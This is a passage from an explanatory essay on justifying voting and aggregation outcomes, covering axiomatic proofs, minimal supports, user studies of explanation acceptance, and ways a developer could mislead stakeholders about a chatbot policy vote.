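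5. In this imaginary group B leads A by 3 and C by 15, and C leads A by 3. These are exactly the margins of three copies of the real profile, or 27 people. The same margins should give the same winner, so B wins there too.
6. Copying everybody three times shouldn't change the result, so B wins among the original nine.

Step 5 needs support because a critic of the Borda rule might deny that only margins matter. That claim follows from cancellation and reinforcement. We can add 25 more people whose rankings reverse those of the imaginary 25. They would produce a complete tie if they voted with the imaginary 25, and also if they voted with the 27. If all 77 vote, the imaginary 25 elect B and the other 52 tie, so B wins by reinforcement. We can also divide the 77 into the 27 and a tied group of 50. Adding a tied group doesn't change who wins, so the 27 must elect B as well.

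The earlier argument from cancellation was shorter and used only the nine real people, but a program can produce this one for any profile. This argument needs at most about as many different building blocks as there are pairs of options, which is where m² comes from. Repeating a block adds almost nothing to the length, because one of the axioms covers any number of copies.

For the same reason, the number of voters hardly affects the length of the explanation. Peters and colleagues give a three-part explanation for an election with four options and eight voters, only one of whom ranks the Borda winner first. In the argument, they copy every voter 16 times. Their explanation for the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, is barely longer, even though it uses the ballots of over 3,000 voters.

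### Why a better method won't help much

Peters and colleagues show that no program using these axioms can shorten the arguments by more than a constant factor. Almost every profile needs Ω(m²) steps, meaning that the number of steps grows at least as fast as m².

The reason becomes clear if we treat the margins as coordinates, so that each profile is a point in space. Three options have three margins and so give three dimensions, while four options give six. Merging two groups of voters adds their coordinates. In three dimensions, all the points we can reach by adding or subtracting copies of two building blocks lie on a plane, and a typical profile does not. In general, an argument that uses fewer building blocks than there are dimensions fails for almost every profile.

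If the argument misses the disputed profile, it can't be valid. Peters and colleagues prove that another voting rule then agrees with Borda on every building block in the argument and obeys the axioms that link profiles, but elects someone else in the disputed case. Their theorem shows that if each voter picks a ranking uniformly at random, the probability that a short explanation exists falls to zero as the number of voters grows. Real voters don't behave like this, but the proof also works for other distributions whose profiles aren't confined to part of the space.

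The length of an explanation therefore depends on how much information the rule uses. Plurality uses only the number of first places for each of the m options, so its information has m dimensions. The same is true of approval voting, where people mark the options they find acceptable and the one with the most marks wins. With their usual axioms, explanations for both rules need Ω(m) steps, and for plurality a number of steps proportional to m is also enough.

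| Options | Dimensions for Borda (pairs of options) | Dimensions for plurality or approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 200 |

The number of steps is only proportional to these figures. People could read either kind of explanation for four options, but a Borda explanation for 200 would be far too long. Peters and colleagues call quadratic length a "nonstarter" for the food-donation service, which chooses among hundreds of organisations. They think linear length may still be viable there, although 200 steps is a lot to read for somebody who wants to know why their food bank missed a delivery.

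Short explanations also don't show that a rule is good. Plurality's explanations are shorter than Borda's partly because plurality ignores all preferences below first place, and the same researchers consider it the worst voting method. A developer who chose a rule because its explanations were short could discard the information that stakeholders most wanted the rule to use.

Axioms that worked directly with Borda scores might offer a way around the Borda bound, allowing explanations of about m steps, because there are only m scores. Peters and colleagues know of no suitable set of such axioms. The nearest candidate is a theorem that Borda is the only rule awarding points by position that never elects an option that loses head-to-head to every other option, but its proof needs an argument about limits that can't be written as a finite chain of steps.

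These results are also about picking a single winner, but a public constitution needs a whole set of principles. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) proposes explaining such selections with price systems. Broadly, a price system gives voters imaginary budgets and records who pays for each selected option, so a group can see what its share of the money bought. The aim is to justify selections that only look unfair and identify those that are unfair.

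### Citing the ballots

If people already accept the voting rule, an explanation doesn't have to argue for it and can just show which parts of the ballots settled the result. *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Scoring Rules in Voting* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2024) takes two kinds of explanation from machine learning. Suppose a bank's program refuses someone a mortgage based on age and income. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision. For example, the program would have refused the applicant at any age with this income. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts whose change could reverse the decision. In this case, the applicant would have got the mortgage at the same age with a higher income.

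In an election, the facts are the entries on the ballots. Here is their example, with four voters and four candidates:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | **A** | **B** | C | D |
| Voter 2 | B | **C** | **D** | A |
| Voter 3 | **A** | **D** | C | B |
| Voter 4 | D | C | A | **B** |

A wins under the Borda rule with 7 points, against 6 each for C and D and 5 for B. The seven entries in bold are an abductive explanation. Voters 1 and 3 give A 3 points each, and voter 4 must give A at least 1 because B is already in last place. So A gets at least 7 points however we fill in the other nine entries. B can then reach at most 6, and C and D at most 7, so A must be among the winners.

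Voter 1's entries for A and C are a contrastive explanation, because swapping them would give C 8 points and A only 5. The six entries in the earlier virtual democracy example, where a program misread three people's second and third choices, are another. Changing all six would replace the warning with a plain answer, and changing only five would not be enough.

Even this tiny election has 14 abductive and 17 contrastive explanations, not counting redundant variants. For an election with eight voters and four options, Contet and colleagues found 3,244 abductive and 321 contrastive explanations. A developer would have to select some of them, presumably the smallest. But under the Borda rule, even the smallest abductive explanation needs at least n − ⌊n/m⌋ entries, where ⌊n/m⌋ is n/m rounded down.

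A simple case shows where the formula comes from. A ballot known to put the winner first gives the winner a lead of at least 1 point over each rival. An unknown ballot might put a rival first and the winner last, which would reduce the lead over that rival by m−1 points, so it takes m−1 known ballots to offset each unknown one. With 3,000 voters and four options, the minimum is 2,250 entries, but an axiomatic explanation for an election of that size is barely longer than one for eight voters.

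In 146 generated elections with 12 voters and four candidates, Contet and colleagues found that the smallest abductive explanation tended to be larger when the winner's lead was smaller (a rank correlation of −0.83) and when voters agreed less (−0.76). Losers are probably most likely to ask for an explanation after a close vote. The researchers concluded that their method doesn't seem suited to explaining results to people, because there are too many explanations and even the smallest are large. Contrastive explanations can be short, though, and one is enough to show a voter how a result could have changed.

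### Citing the majorities

Explanations get shorter if they cite majority results instead of ballots. Suppose a panel compares five ways to answer a question about picking locks, and a majority settles each of the ten pairs:

| Response | Beats |
|---|---|
| A (refuse) | D, E |
| B (warn) | A, C, E |
| C (answer plainly) | A, E |
| D (ask for the reason) | B, C |
| E (recommend a locksmith) | D |

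Such a record of who beats whom is a tournament. Under the Copeland rule, which counts the comparisons each option wins, the warning wins with three. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) uses minimal supports to explain such results. A minimal support is a set of comparisons that guarantees the win however the others turn out, and that no longer guarantees it if any comparison is removed.

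Four of the ten comparisons are enough here:

- B beats A, C and E.
- A beats D.

B has at least three wins. Each of the other responses has lost at least once, so none can win more than three of its four comparisons, and B is at least tied for first. If we remove any one of the four results, some rival might have won all its comparisons and overtaken B. For example, without the result that A beats D, D might have four wins.

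The same four comparisons also explain why B is selected under a different rule, the uncovered set. This set contains every option that, for each rival, beats either that rival or something that beats it. B beats A, C and E directly, and A beats D. Contet and colleagues automatically turn supports into sentences like these, with one line for each rival.

The size of a support depends on the rule. The table below gives the smallest possible number of majority results in a support when there are 200 options. The top cycle is the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside the group.

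| Rule | To explain a winner | To explain a loser |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | 199 | 199 to 10,000 |
| Uncovered set | 199 | 199 |
| Copeland | 199 to 19,701 | 100 to 200 |

With 200 options, explaining why one is the Copeland winner takes 199 pairwise comparisons if it beats every other option, and nearly all of the 19,900 if the options are almost evenly matched. So a close result can lengthen these explanations too.

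Some rules depend on the size of each majority as well as its direction, so a support for their outcomes consists of individual preferences between two options. The maximin rule, for example, picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is best. The original nine people express 27 such preferences, but ten are enough to justify the warning. Five are from people who prefer it to refusal, and five are from people who prefer it to plain answering. These guarantee the warning at least five votes in each of its comparisons and limit each rival to at most four against it. For maximin and Borda, the size of a smallest support grows with the number of voters as well as the number of options.

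Contet and colleagues gave fast algorithms for finding the smallest supports under five of their six rules. For the sixth, a version of the uncovered set that takes the size of majorities into account, deciding whether a support of a given size exists is NP-complete.

Supports could be useful when the data are incomplete, as they usually are in AI training. If the panel had never compared C with D or E, for example, the warning would still be a Copeland winner, because the four results that guarantee this don't include those pairs. A developer could point this out to anyone who objects to the missing comparisons. But the available comparisons have to include a support, and scattered judgments are unlikely to include one. Contet and colleagues developed the method for elections and tournaments, and have not tried it on preference data from an AI system.

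### Explaining why an option lost

The people who wanted the locksmith (E) may care less about why the warning won than about why their own option lost. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2026) also defines a support for a losing option, which is a minimal set of comparisons that guarantees the option loses.

Three comparisons are enough to explain why the locksmith lost overall, without identifying the winner. A, B and C all beat it, so it can win at most one comparison. The ten comparisons produce ten wins, an average of two per option, so some option must have at least two.

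Asking for the reason (D) is harder to dismiss because it has two wins, which is exactly the average. Dismissing it takes five comparisons: D's losses to A and E, which limit it to two wins, and B's three wins over A, C and E.

Explanations of a loss tend to be smaller than explanations of a win, and under the Copeland rule they never need more comparisons than there are options. But under the top cycle rule, explaining a loss can take far more comparisons, because the explanation has to show that every option in some group beats every option outside it. Contet and colleagues use size as a stand-in for simplicity and leave it to user studies to determine which explanations people prefer.

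### Imitating a complicated rule

Some rules are hard to follow even when the organisers publish everything. One example is the Schulze method, which compares chains of majority victories and is used by LiquidFeedback, an online deliberation platform. *Learning to Explain Voting Rules* (Kang, Han and Xia, 2023), mentioned by Contet and colleagues, proposes another approach to explaining such rules. A program learns a decision tree, a diagram of simple questions that leads to a winner. One question might be whether some option beats all the others. If one does, it wins, and if not, the tree continues to another question. The diagrams are readable but cover only a small number of candidates.

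A learned tree only imitates the rule, so the two can give different results. If the tree picks a different winner in the disputed case, it doesn't explain the decision. If it picks the same winner, the path through the tree still only summarizes how the rule tends to behave, and the rule's calculation may have depended on something else. That may be good enough for teaching people roughly how a platform works, but it's a weak basis for telling someone why they lost.

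### Which explanation to give

The different kinds of explanation trade off accuracy about the rule, moral force and length:

| Explanation | Does it match the rule actually used? | Does it give a moral reason? | How long is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiomatic proof | It matches the outcome, but not always the rule | Yes, for people who accept the axioms | Proportional to m² for Borda and m for plurality |
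| Abductive explanation | Yes | No | At least n − ⌊n/m⌋ ballot entries for Borda |
| Contrastive explanation | Yes | No | Sometimes only two entries, but more when the winner has a large lead |
| Minimal support | Yes | No | From m−1 to nearly all majority results for a Copeland winner |
| Decision tree | Approximately | No | Short if the tree is small |

Contet and colleagues object that an axiomatic proof doesn't explain how anyone made a decision. It shows why the decision is good, but good reasons may support several outcomes. For example, if the developer used the Borda rule, justifying the warning with the Condorcet principle wouldn't explain how the developer reached that decision.

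A developer can avoid this problem by choosing axioms that characterise the rule. Peters and colleagues suggest promising users in advance that outcomes will satisfy certain principles, then using an explanation to show that a particular outcome satisfies them. If the principles are the Borda axioms and the rule is Borda, the explanation both matches the rule and gives a moral reason for the result, but it is longer.

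Minimal supports are open to the opposite objection. In the five-response example, a majority prefers asking for the reason (D) to giving a warning (B), and the support for B leaves this out because it makes no difference under the Copeland rule. Someone who prefers D could verify all four comparisons and still ask why the number of wins should count for more than the majority that prefers D. Answering that requires an argument for the Copeland rule, which the support doesn't contain.

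The right explanation depends on what the person disputes. If a society's statutes prescribe the Copeland rule, a member who doubts the result probably needs only a support. A member who thinks the statutes are unfair needs a moral argument. A system that makes hundreds of decisions a day could publish one long argument for its rule and attach a short support to each decision. Stakeholders would have to trust the proof that the axioms lead to that rule, or have someone check it, but they wouldn't have to reread it each time a decision went against them.

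## Whether explanations make people accept an outcome

A developer could publish a flawless argument for the Borda rule, briefly explain every decision, and still not convince anyone who wanted the chatbot to refuse. Researchers have run several experiments on how often explanations convince people, mostly about votes, shared rent and city budgets, with mixed but fairly encouraging results.

Such experiments can measure at least four things, namely whether people accept an outcome, are satisfied with it, understand it, and can spot a bad decision. Suppose someone who wanted a refusal learns that the chatbot will answer with a warning. She accepts the outcome if she thinks the warning won rightfully, and she is satisfied if she is happy with it. She understands it if she can work out how the rankings led to it, for instance by predicting what would happen if two people changed their minds.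 She can spot a bad decision if she would notice that the developer had miscounted or announced the wrong winner. People can accept a result they dislike. If an explanation made them accept every result, they would be worse at spotting bad ones.

Researchers don't always separate willingness to comply with a result from thinking it fair. In *How voting rules impact legitimacy*, Hausladen, Hänggli Fricker and colleagues (2024) had 120 people rate ballot formats on a single statement that they would comply with the result and accept it as a fair reflection of everyone's opinions. Participants rated majority voting lower than range voting, in which voters give every option a score. But a low rating could mean that they wouldn't comply, thought the result unfair, or felt unrepresented.

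According to procedural justice theory, people are more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if the process seems fair to them, which is a reason to expect explanations to help. Contet and colleagues cite this theory as motivation for their work on losing options. They also cite research on transparency which found that publishing everything needed to recompute an algorithm's decision isn't enough to make people trust it. If so, showing the Borda arithmetic to stakeholders whose preferred option lost won't do much to make them accept the outcome.

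### An election between cereal brands

*Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) reports the most direct test, with 465 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant played one of 29 voters choosing the best of three cereal brands. The brands came from a distant country so that participants wouldn't bring their own tastes to the task.

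To give participants a stake in the result, the researchers assigned each of them a ranking of the brands and tied a bonus to the winner. Compared with the bonus for a third-choice win, the bonus was twice as large for a second-choice win and four times as large for a first-choice win, though the first choice never won. Participants saw how many voters had reported each ranking and which brand had won, but not which voting rule had picked it. Then 158 of them got no explanation, 153 read reasons that other people had written, and 154 read reasons that a program had generated.

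The crowd-written reasons came from 15 workers, who each wrote three in favour of the announced winner in each test case. Another 20 workers picked the most convincing ones, and participants saw the top three. The program used six statistics about the votes, such as the number of first places and the Borda score. It discarded any statistic on which another brand did better than the winner. For each remaining statistic, it added up the winner's leads over the two rivals and divided the total by the highest value a brand could reach. It then presented the three statistics with the highest scores, or all of them if fewer than three remained.

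Participants answered two main questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The satisfaction question asked how satisfied they were with the selection mechanism ending up with this winner, and the acceptance question asked whether the winner was rightfully elected. Anyone who answered 1 or 2 to the acceptance question could name a brand that should have won instead. (The researchers also asked how participants felt about missing the full bonus, and discarded the answers of anyone who said they were happy about it.)

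Both kinds of reasons significantly raised average satisfaction and acceptance. They closed between 13% and 22% of the gap between the average score without reasons and a perfect 5. If the average had been 3, that would be a gain of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points. The effect is modest, but people who have just missed out on money are unlikely to give a perfect score. The gains were larger among participants whose last choice won, who had the most reason to complain.

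Only the program's reasons significantly reduced the share of participants who thought another brand should have won. That share was significantly lower with the program's reasons than with either crowd-written reasons or no reasons.

### The same ballots with different winners

The experiment had six test cases but only four sets of ballots, because the researchers used two sets twice and announced a different winner each time. If we call the brands X, Y and Z and read the published vote counts in alphabetical order of the rankings, one of these sets looks like this:

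| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| X>Y>Z | 1 |
| X>Z>Y | 4 |
| Y>X>Z | 7 |
| Y>Z>X | 6 |
| Z>X>Y | 7 |
| Z>Y>X | 4 |

The six statistics then come out as follows:

| Statistic | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 5 | **13** | 11 |
| First and second places together | 19 | 18 | **21** |
| Borda points | 24 | 31 | **32** |
| Rivals beaten one-to-one | 0 | 1 | **2** |
| Last places (fewer is better) | 10 | 11 | **8** |
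| Most voters preferring any one rival (fewer is better) | 17 | 15 | **14** |

Some participants learned that Y had won, and others that Z had. Y is ahead only on first places, so the program's explanation for Y could include only that reason. Z is ahead on everything else, though often narrowly. It beats Y, for example, by 15 votes to 14. The program's explanation for Z listed its one-to-one victories, its first and second places, and its small number of last places, because these three statistics scored highest. Z's lead in one-to-one victories is 2 over X and 1 over Y, out of a possible 2, which gives a score of 1.5. The other two statistics score 5/29 each, or about 0.17. Borda points were left out because they score slightly lower, at 9/58, or about 0.16.

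Reasons made the most difference for Z and for the corresponding winner in the other pair. For the two winners that led only on first places, they raised acceptance only slightly and didn't raise satisfaction. Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues think this is because people already know the plurality rule. People seem to need an argument for a brand's win only when another brand had more first places.

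That can't be the whole explanation, because reasons did raise satisfaction in the two test cases outside these pairs, where the winner led on all six statistics, including first places. Perhaps reasons help little when they only repeat what is already obvious from the table of votes. Even the crowd struggled to say something new about Y, since two of its three reasons were about first places.

For the same ballots, explanations raised acceptance of both winners at least a little, so a rise in acceptance is not evidence that the right option won.

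Some of the crowd-written reasons also cited statistics on which the winner was not the best. One reason for Z cited first places, where Y led 13 to 11. In the other pair, the winner had the most first places, but it received reasons about its one-to-one comparisons and its combined first and second places. Another brand did better on both, and the winner came last of the three on the second. The program can't produce such reasons because it drops every statistic on which the winner trails. This may be why its reasons were better at persuading people that no other brand deserved to win, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

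The explanation that produced higher acceptance sometimes produced lower satisfaction. When Z won, the program's reasons led to higher acceptance but lower satisfaction than the crowd's. When the first-place leader in the other pair won, the program's reasons led to lower acceptance but higher satisfaction. A developer therefore has to decide which matters more before choosing an explanation. Acceptance is surely more relevant to a decision's legitimacy, because the losers may have good reasons to remain unhappy.

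These reasons are much weaker than axiomatic justifications. The Condorcet principle applies to the fact that Z beats both rivals one-to-one, but nobody told the participants why that fact should decide the election, or that other principles favour Y. The experiment is good evidence that true and relevant facts about the votes can make losers somewhat more accepting, but it has little bearing on whether they would follow an argument from axioms.

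### Dividing rent, goods and earnings

Fair division offers another way to study how people respond to axioms, because some of its axioms are easy to check. Checking envy-freeness, which the rent-division site Spliddit relies on, takes only a few subtractions. But the survey *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) gives an example of an envy-free division that is absurd. Three housemates share a rent of $3. Each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. If the first housemate pays the whole rent and the others live for free, nobody envies anybody. The first housemate gains nothing from paying $3 for a room they value at $3, but would also gain nothing from a free room they value at nothing.

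If each of them pays $1 instead, everyone gains $2. This is the maximin solution, the envy-free division that makes the smallest gain as large as possible. In *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, Gal, Mash and colleagues (2017) asked Spliddit users to judge divisions of their own rent. The users judged the maximin solution significantly fairer than an arbitrary envy-free one. Spliddit has used it since April 2015. The study compared outcomes rather than explanations, but it gives a reason not to rely on a single appealing axiom. An outcome can satisfy the axiom, in a way everyone can verify, and still strike people as less fair than an alternative.

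*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations in a laboratory, where groups divided goods with the help of an algorithm. The groups read about the fairness properties that the algorithm guaranteed, saw how their inputs led to the allocation, and finally could change it. Explaining the properties did not make the allocation seem fairer on its own. Showing how inputs led to the allocation had mixed effects, since some people discovered things they disliked. Letting the group adjust the allocation consistently made it seem fairer.

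This is discouraging for a developer who hopes that a list of axioms will be enough. It suggests that people care about having some control as well as hearing reasons. *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* (2023) reports a similar pattern. Explanations made people see the information they received as fairer, while the chance to contest a decision made them see the procedure as fairer. Both contributed to overall fairness ratings. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

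Nizri and colleagues got a more hopeful result with the Shapley value, a way to divide joint earnings that follows from a few axioms. Each person's share is the average of what they add to the group over every order in which the members could join. Suppose Ann owns a right-hand glove, Ben and Cal each own a left-hand one, and a pair sells for $60. Ann completes a pair in four of the six possible orders, so she gets $40. Ben and Cal each complete a pair in only one of the six, when they join right after Ann and before the other, so they get $10 each. Many people find this division odd, since no pair is possible without a left-hand glove either.

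The researchers' program splits such a problem into smaller ones whose fair division is easy to see. It then shows that the smaller problems add up to the original, so their payoffs should add up too. In an experiment with 210 participants, people who read these explanations rated Shapley payoffs as significantly fairer than did people who read a standard general explanation.

The argument used in the experiment is structured much like those for the warning and the refusal, which split the nine people into groups with obvious winners and then merged the groups. The experiment is the best available evidence that such arguments can influence ordinary people. But adding up sums of money is more familiar than merging hypothetical elections, and the experiment measured how fair participants found the payoffs, not whether they could follow or check the argument.

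### Explaining how a city spent its budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects a city should fund. Most cities use a greedy rule, which funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The Method of Equal Shares instead gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it together. If 100 voters share a budget of 10,000 francs, each starts with 100 francs, so a project that costs 3,000 needs at least 30 supporters. Under the greedy rule, 51 voters who support the same projects could decide how to spend all 10,000.

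Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, showed 180 students in Zurich the results of both rules for a fictional vote on 24 projects. The students rated each result and then received one of three explanations. Some learned how the rules work. Some saw graphs of how much of the spending went to projects that individual voters had supported. The others saw how each rule had divided the money between districts and between types of project. All of them then rated the rules again. These are the average fairness ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2:

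| Explanation | Greedy rule, before and after | Equal Shares, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| How the rules work | 0.11 → 0.16 | 0.54 → 1.03 |
| What individual voters got | slightly negative → slightly positive | 0.63 → 0.80 |
| What districts and categories got | near 0 → −0.31 | 0.64 → 0.97 |

The greedy rule's rating fell once students saw how unevenly it spread the money, so they were responding to what the explanations contained and did not find a rule fairer simply because it was explained. That is reassuring, because an explanation should be able to count against a decision.

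Students who learned how the rules work rated Equal Shares as fairer and more trustworthy than the greedy rule, although only 49% said they understood Equal Shares a lot or a great deal, compared with 87% for the greedy rule. People may not need to understand a rule to trust it, but trust without understanding is worth less if the rule ever goes wrong.

Every group in the study received an explanation, so part of the change may come from looking at the results a second time. The wording of the trust scale also changed between the two ratings, so the fairness figures are more reliable than the trust figures. The votes were simulated, so nobody had lost a vote they had actually cast. Students still rated the greedy result as fairer if it funded more of their favourite projects, but their fairness ratings for Equal Shares had no significant link to how many of their favourites it funded.

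### Stated principles and actual choices

To justify an outcome, a developer needs to know which axioms the stakeholders accept. *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (Rosenfeld and Talmon, 2021) found that people's answers when asked about axioms can be a poor guide to which outcomes they prefer.

In their first experiment, 60 students in Israel and 40 in Poland played the manager of a shopping mall with a grant of 10 million shekels. They saw what each of five projects would cost and how much revenue it would bring each of five stores. In each of five problems, they chose the set of projects they thought best from five sets, each of which the researchers had computed with a different rule. One rule maximised the sum of the stores' gains, one maximised the gain of the worst-off store, and one maximised the product of the gains. Maximising the product favours balanced gains.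 For two stores, gains of 5 and 5 have a product of 25, while gains of 9 and 2 have a larger sum but a product of 18. The other two rules aimed at proportional representation.

Students picked the product rule's solution most often, in 37% of Israeli and 41% of Polish choices. The sum's solution came next, at 31% and 29%. But when the students ranked verbal descriptions of three of the principles by importance, they clearly put the sum first. Only 23% of the Israeli students and 17.5% of the Polish students ranked the principles in roughly the order their own choices implied.

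Rosenfeld and Talmon admit that their wording may be partly to blame. They described the product rule as roughly balancing the gains across stores, which isn't quite accurate. Still, about 40% of the students chose the same rule's solution in at least four of the five problems, so their choices weren't random. If the nine stakeholders say they accept the Condorcet principle, a careful developer would therefore also show them a few elections and check whether they pick the Condorcet winner, much as the program Cailloux and Endriss imagined would do.

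The two budgeting experiments seem to give conflicting results on proportionality. Yang and colleagues' students favoured Equal Shares, a proportional rule, but Rosenfeld and Talmon's students chose each proportional rule's solution less than 8% of the time. The tasks were quite different, though. In Rosenfeld and Talmon's mall task, the proportional rules had to treat each store as a voter who approved of its three most profitable projects, which discarded most of the information the students had. I would not conclude from either experiment that people have a settled view on proportionality.

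### A vote that everybody lost

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied "losers' consent", the willingness of people who lose to accept a decision as legitimate. They arranged for all 181 participants to lose. Each voted on three proposals about work, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then learned that the decision had gone the other way.

Some participants first spent about 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Others saw an interactive display before they learned the result, and the rest had both or neither. The display showed the interviewees as a crowd of avatars, arranged by how much a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants could click on an avatar to hear that person explain their experiences.

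Among people who had skipped the interview, those who saw the display trusted the outcome more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and said they better understood how the group had reached it (0.77). They were also somewhat more willing to abide by the decision (0.34), though this result was less certain. Support for the policies themselves hardly changed. People apparently came to trust a decision they still disagreed with, which is known as losers' consent.

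However, the interview reduced the display's effect on trust by 0.53, leaving a gain of only about 0.18 for people who had both. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and reacted more strongly when they lost. If so, explanations may be least effective for the people who contributed most, such as stakeholders who spent hours training a model of their preferences.

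The gains in trust and reported understanding also call for caution because they concerned a process that had not taken place as described. The recordings were real, but the researchers had selected which profiles to display so that the majority matched the announced results. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that was mostly against it, and opponents saw one that was mostly in favor. Some participants suspected that the vote percentages were not real until they heard their own voice in the display, which convinced them that it contained genuine people.

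### Understanding the rule and noticing mistakes

Self-reported understanding is easy to collect but may be wrong. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) tested understanding with tasks that have right answers. The 271 participants saw five friends' ratings of ten restaurants and the restaurant a program recommended. Four of the friends had similar tastes and the fifth did not. The program picked the restaurant with the highest total rating, the highest minimum rating, or the most ratings above 3.

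A third of the participants saw only the ratings and recommendations. Another third also read a one-sentence reason, for example that the restaurant had the highest total. The rest read the sentence and saw a bar chart. After six practice examples, everyone had to predict recommendations, work out which change in the ratings would alter a recommendation, and say whether a given recommendation was correct. These were the average scores:

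| | Predicting the recommendation | Finding a change that alters it | Spotting an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 52% | 82% |
| Sentence | 81% | 54% | 91% |
| Sentence and chart | 74% | 53% | 84% |

Explanations had no significant effect on the overall score or on how well people thought they understood the program. The group given explanations in sentences did best on every task, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Participants without explanations had probably worked out the rule from the examples. The choice of rule made more difference, as people understood the lowest-rating rule significantly better than the one that counts ratings above 3. People rated their understanding lower after attempting the tasks, so they had been somewhat overconfident.

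The high scores for spotting errors are less impressive because the question had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The task also covers only one kind of bad decision, in which the program fails to follow its own rule. It doesn't test whether anyone would notice that the rule itself was unfair to the friend with unusual tastes. Noticing an unfair rule may be the more important skill for a stakeholder who wants to challenge a chatbot's policy.

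### No tests of step-by-step proofs

Nobody appears to have tested a full axiomatic proof on lay people. In a 2022 survey, Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues classified nine papers on explaining or justifying election results, including work by Cailloux and Endriss, Boixel and Endriss, Nardi and colleagues, and Peters and colleagues. Only the paper with the cereal experiment included a user study. Four years later, Contet and colleagues still cite that experiment as their evidence that explanations help losers.

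One obstacle is that axioms are hard to present. *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-Enabled Collective Intelligence* (Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2017) examines how people think a group should combine its members' judgments when the arguments conflict, as on a jury. Awad and colleagues showed participants examples of votes and possible outcomes instead of explaining the rules, because general logical principles are difficult for people without training in logic. Participants mostly preferred adopting the view with the most votes to never contradicting any member, though this depended on the situation. Examples reveal which outcomes people like, but to be persuaded by a proof, people must endorse a principle and then accept its consequences even when they dislike them.

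The experiments also leave gaps in what they measured after giving people an explanation:

| Experiment | Acceptance | Satisfaction | Understanding | Spotting a bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues, cereal brands | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Only fairness and trust | No | Self-rated | No |
| Fulay and colleagues | Trust and willingness to comply | No | Self-rated | No |
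| Waterschoot and colleagues | No | No | Self-rated and tested | Only breaches of the rule |

None of these studies measured both whether people accepted a decision and whether they could spot a bad one, so they can't show whether an explanation helps people judge or merely calms them down. To test a proof properly, researchers could give some readers a valid argument for the warning and others an argument with a faulty step. A good format would make readers more likely to accept the valid argument and less likely to accept the faulty one.

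None of these experiments concerned how an AI system should behave, either. The nine people disagree about what a chatbot should tell strangers, which some of them may regard as a moral question. Participants in the cereal experiment had a small bonus at stake and no convictions about the brands. People with strong convictions might pay closer attention to an argument, or they might reject any argument for a conclusion they oppose.

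## How a justification can mislead or be manipulated

A valid argument from appealing principles can still mislead readers. The developer can pick whichever argument suits a decision already made, or describe a rule that the system doesn't follow. Stakeholders can report false rankings, and organisers can change who votes and what they vote on.

### Choosing the axioms after seeing the result

Suppose the developer of the lock-picking chatbot wants it to refuse. After collecting the nine rankings, the developer publishes the argument that derives refusal from tops-only and five other axioms. A developer who wanted the warning could instead publish the argument from the Condorcet principle. Neither would have said anything false, but the nine people wouldn't learn that an equally valid argument supports a different answer.

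The coherence theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only stops a single normative basis from justifying two outcomes, and these developers use different bases. Nontriviality doesn't prevent it either, because it only requires each basis to be consistent on its own. A corpus can contain many consistent bases that contradict one another, and a more varied corpus gives the developer more freedom to choose among them.

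That freedom has limits, and a developer who wanted plain answers (C) would struggle to justify them. The warning (B) has three first places and no last places, while C has two first places and four last places. Every rule that awards points by position therefore ranks B above C, unless it gives every position the same points. B also beats C head to head, 7 to 2. A justification for C would need an axiom that few people have defended.

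Readers probably won't notice the selection by themselves. In the cereal experiment, researchers announced two different winners for the same ballots, and explanations raised acceptance of both. Those explanations cited facts about the votes rather than axioms, but there is no obvious reason a one-sided selection of axioms would work less well.

The best reply on the developer's behalf is that every argument selects its premises, and people can at least see an axiom and reject it. Someone who reads that only first choices count can object. But a principle is easier to judge next to its rival. Tops-only may sound fair until a reader learns that all four people who wanted a refusal ranked the warning second, and that the rival argument takes this into account.

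### Claiming a rule that the system doesn't follow

Abramowitz and Mattei's *Axiomatic Choice* treats a decision as a combination of a profile of reported rankings, a rule and an outcome. A statement about the decision is deceptive if it implies that any of these differed from what it actually was. People can often see the profile and the outcome, but the rule is harder to check because it also determines what would have happened if people had reported other rankings. The paper calls false claims about these hypothetical outcomes "counterfactual deception."

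The warning is both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner, so the developer could tell one stakeholder that the chatbot follows the Borda rule and another that it follows a rule that always elects Condorcet winners. Each could check the nine rankings and confirm that the warning wins under the rule they were told about. But at least one of the claims is false, because the Borda rule doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner. The stakeholders might discover this by comparing their messages, inspecting the rule, or collecting explanations of several decisions until one doesn't fit the rule they were told about.

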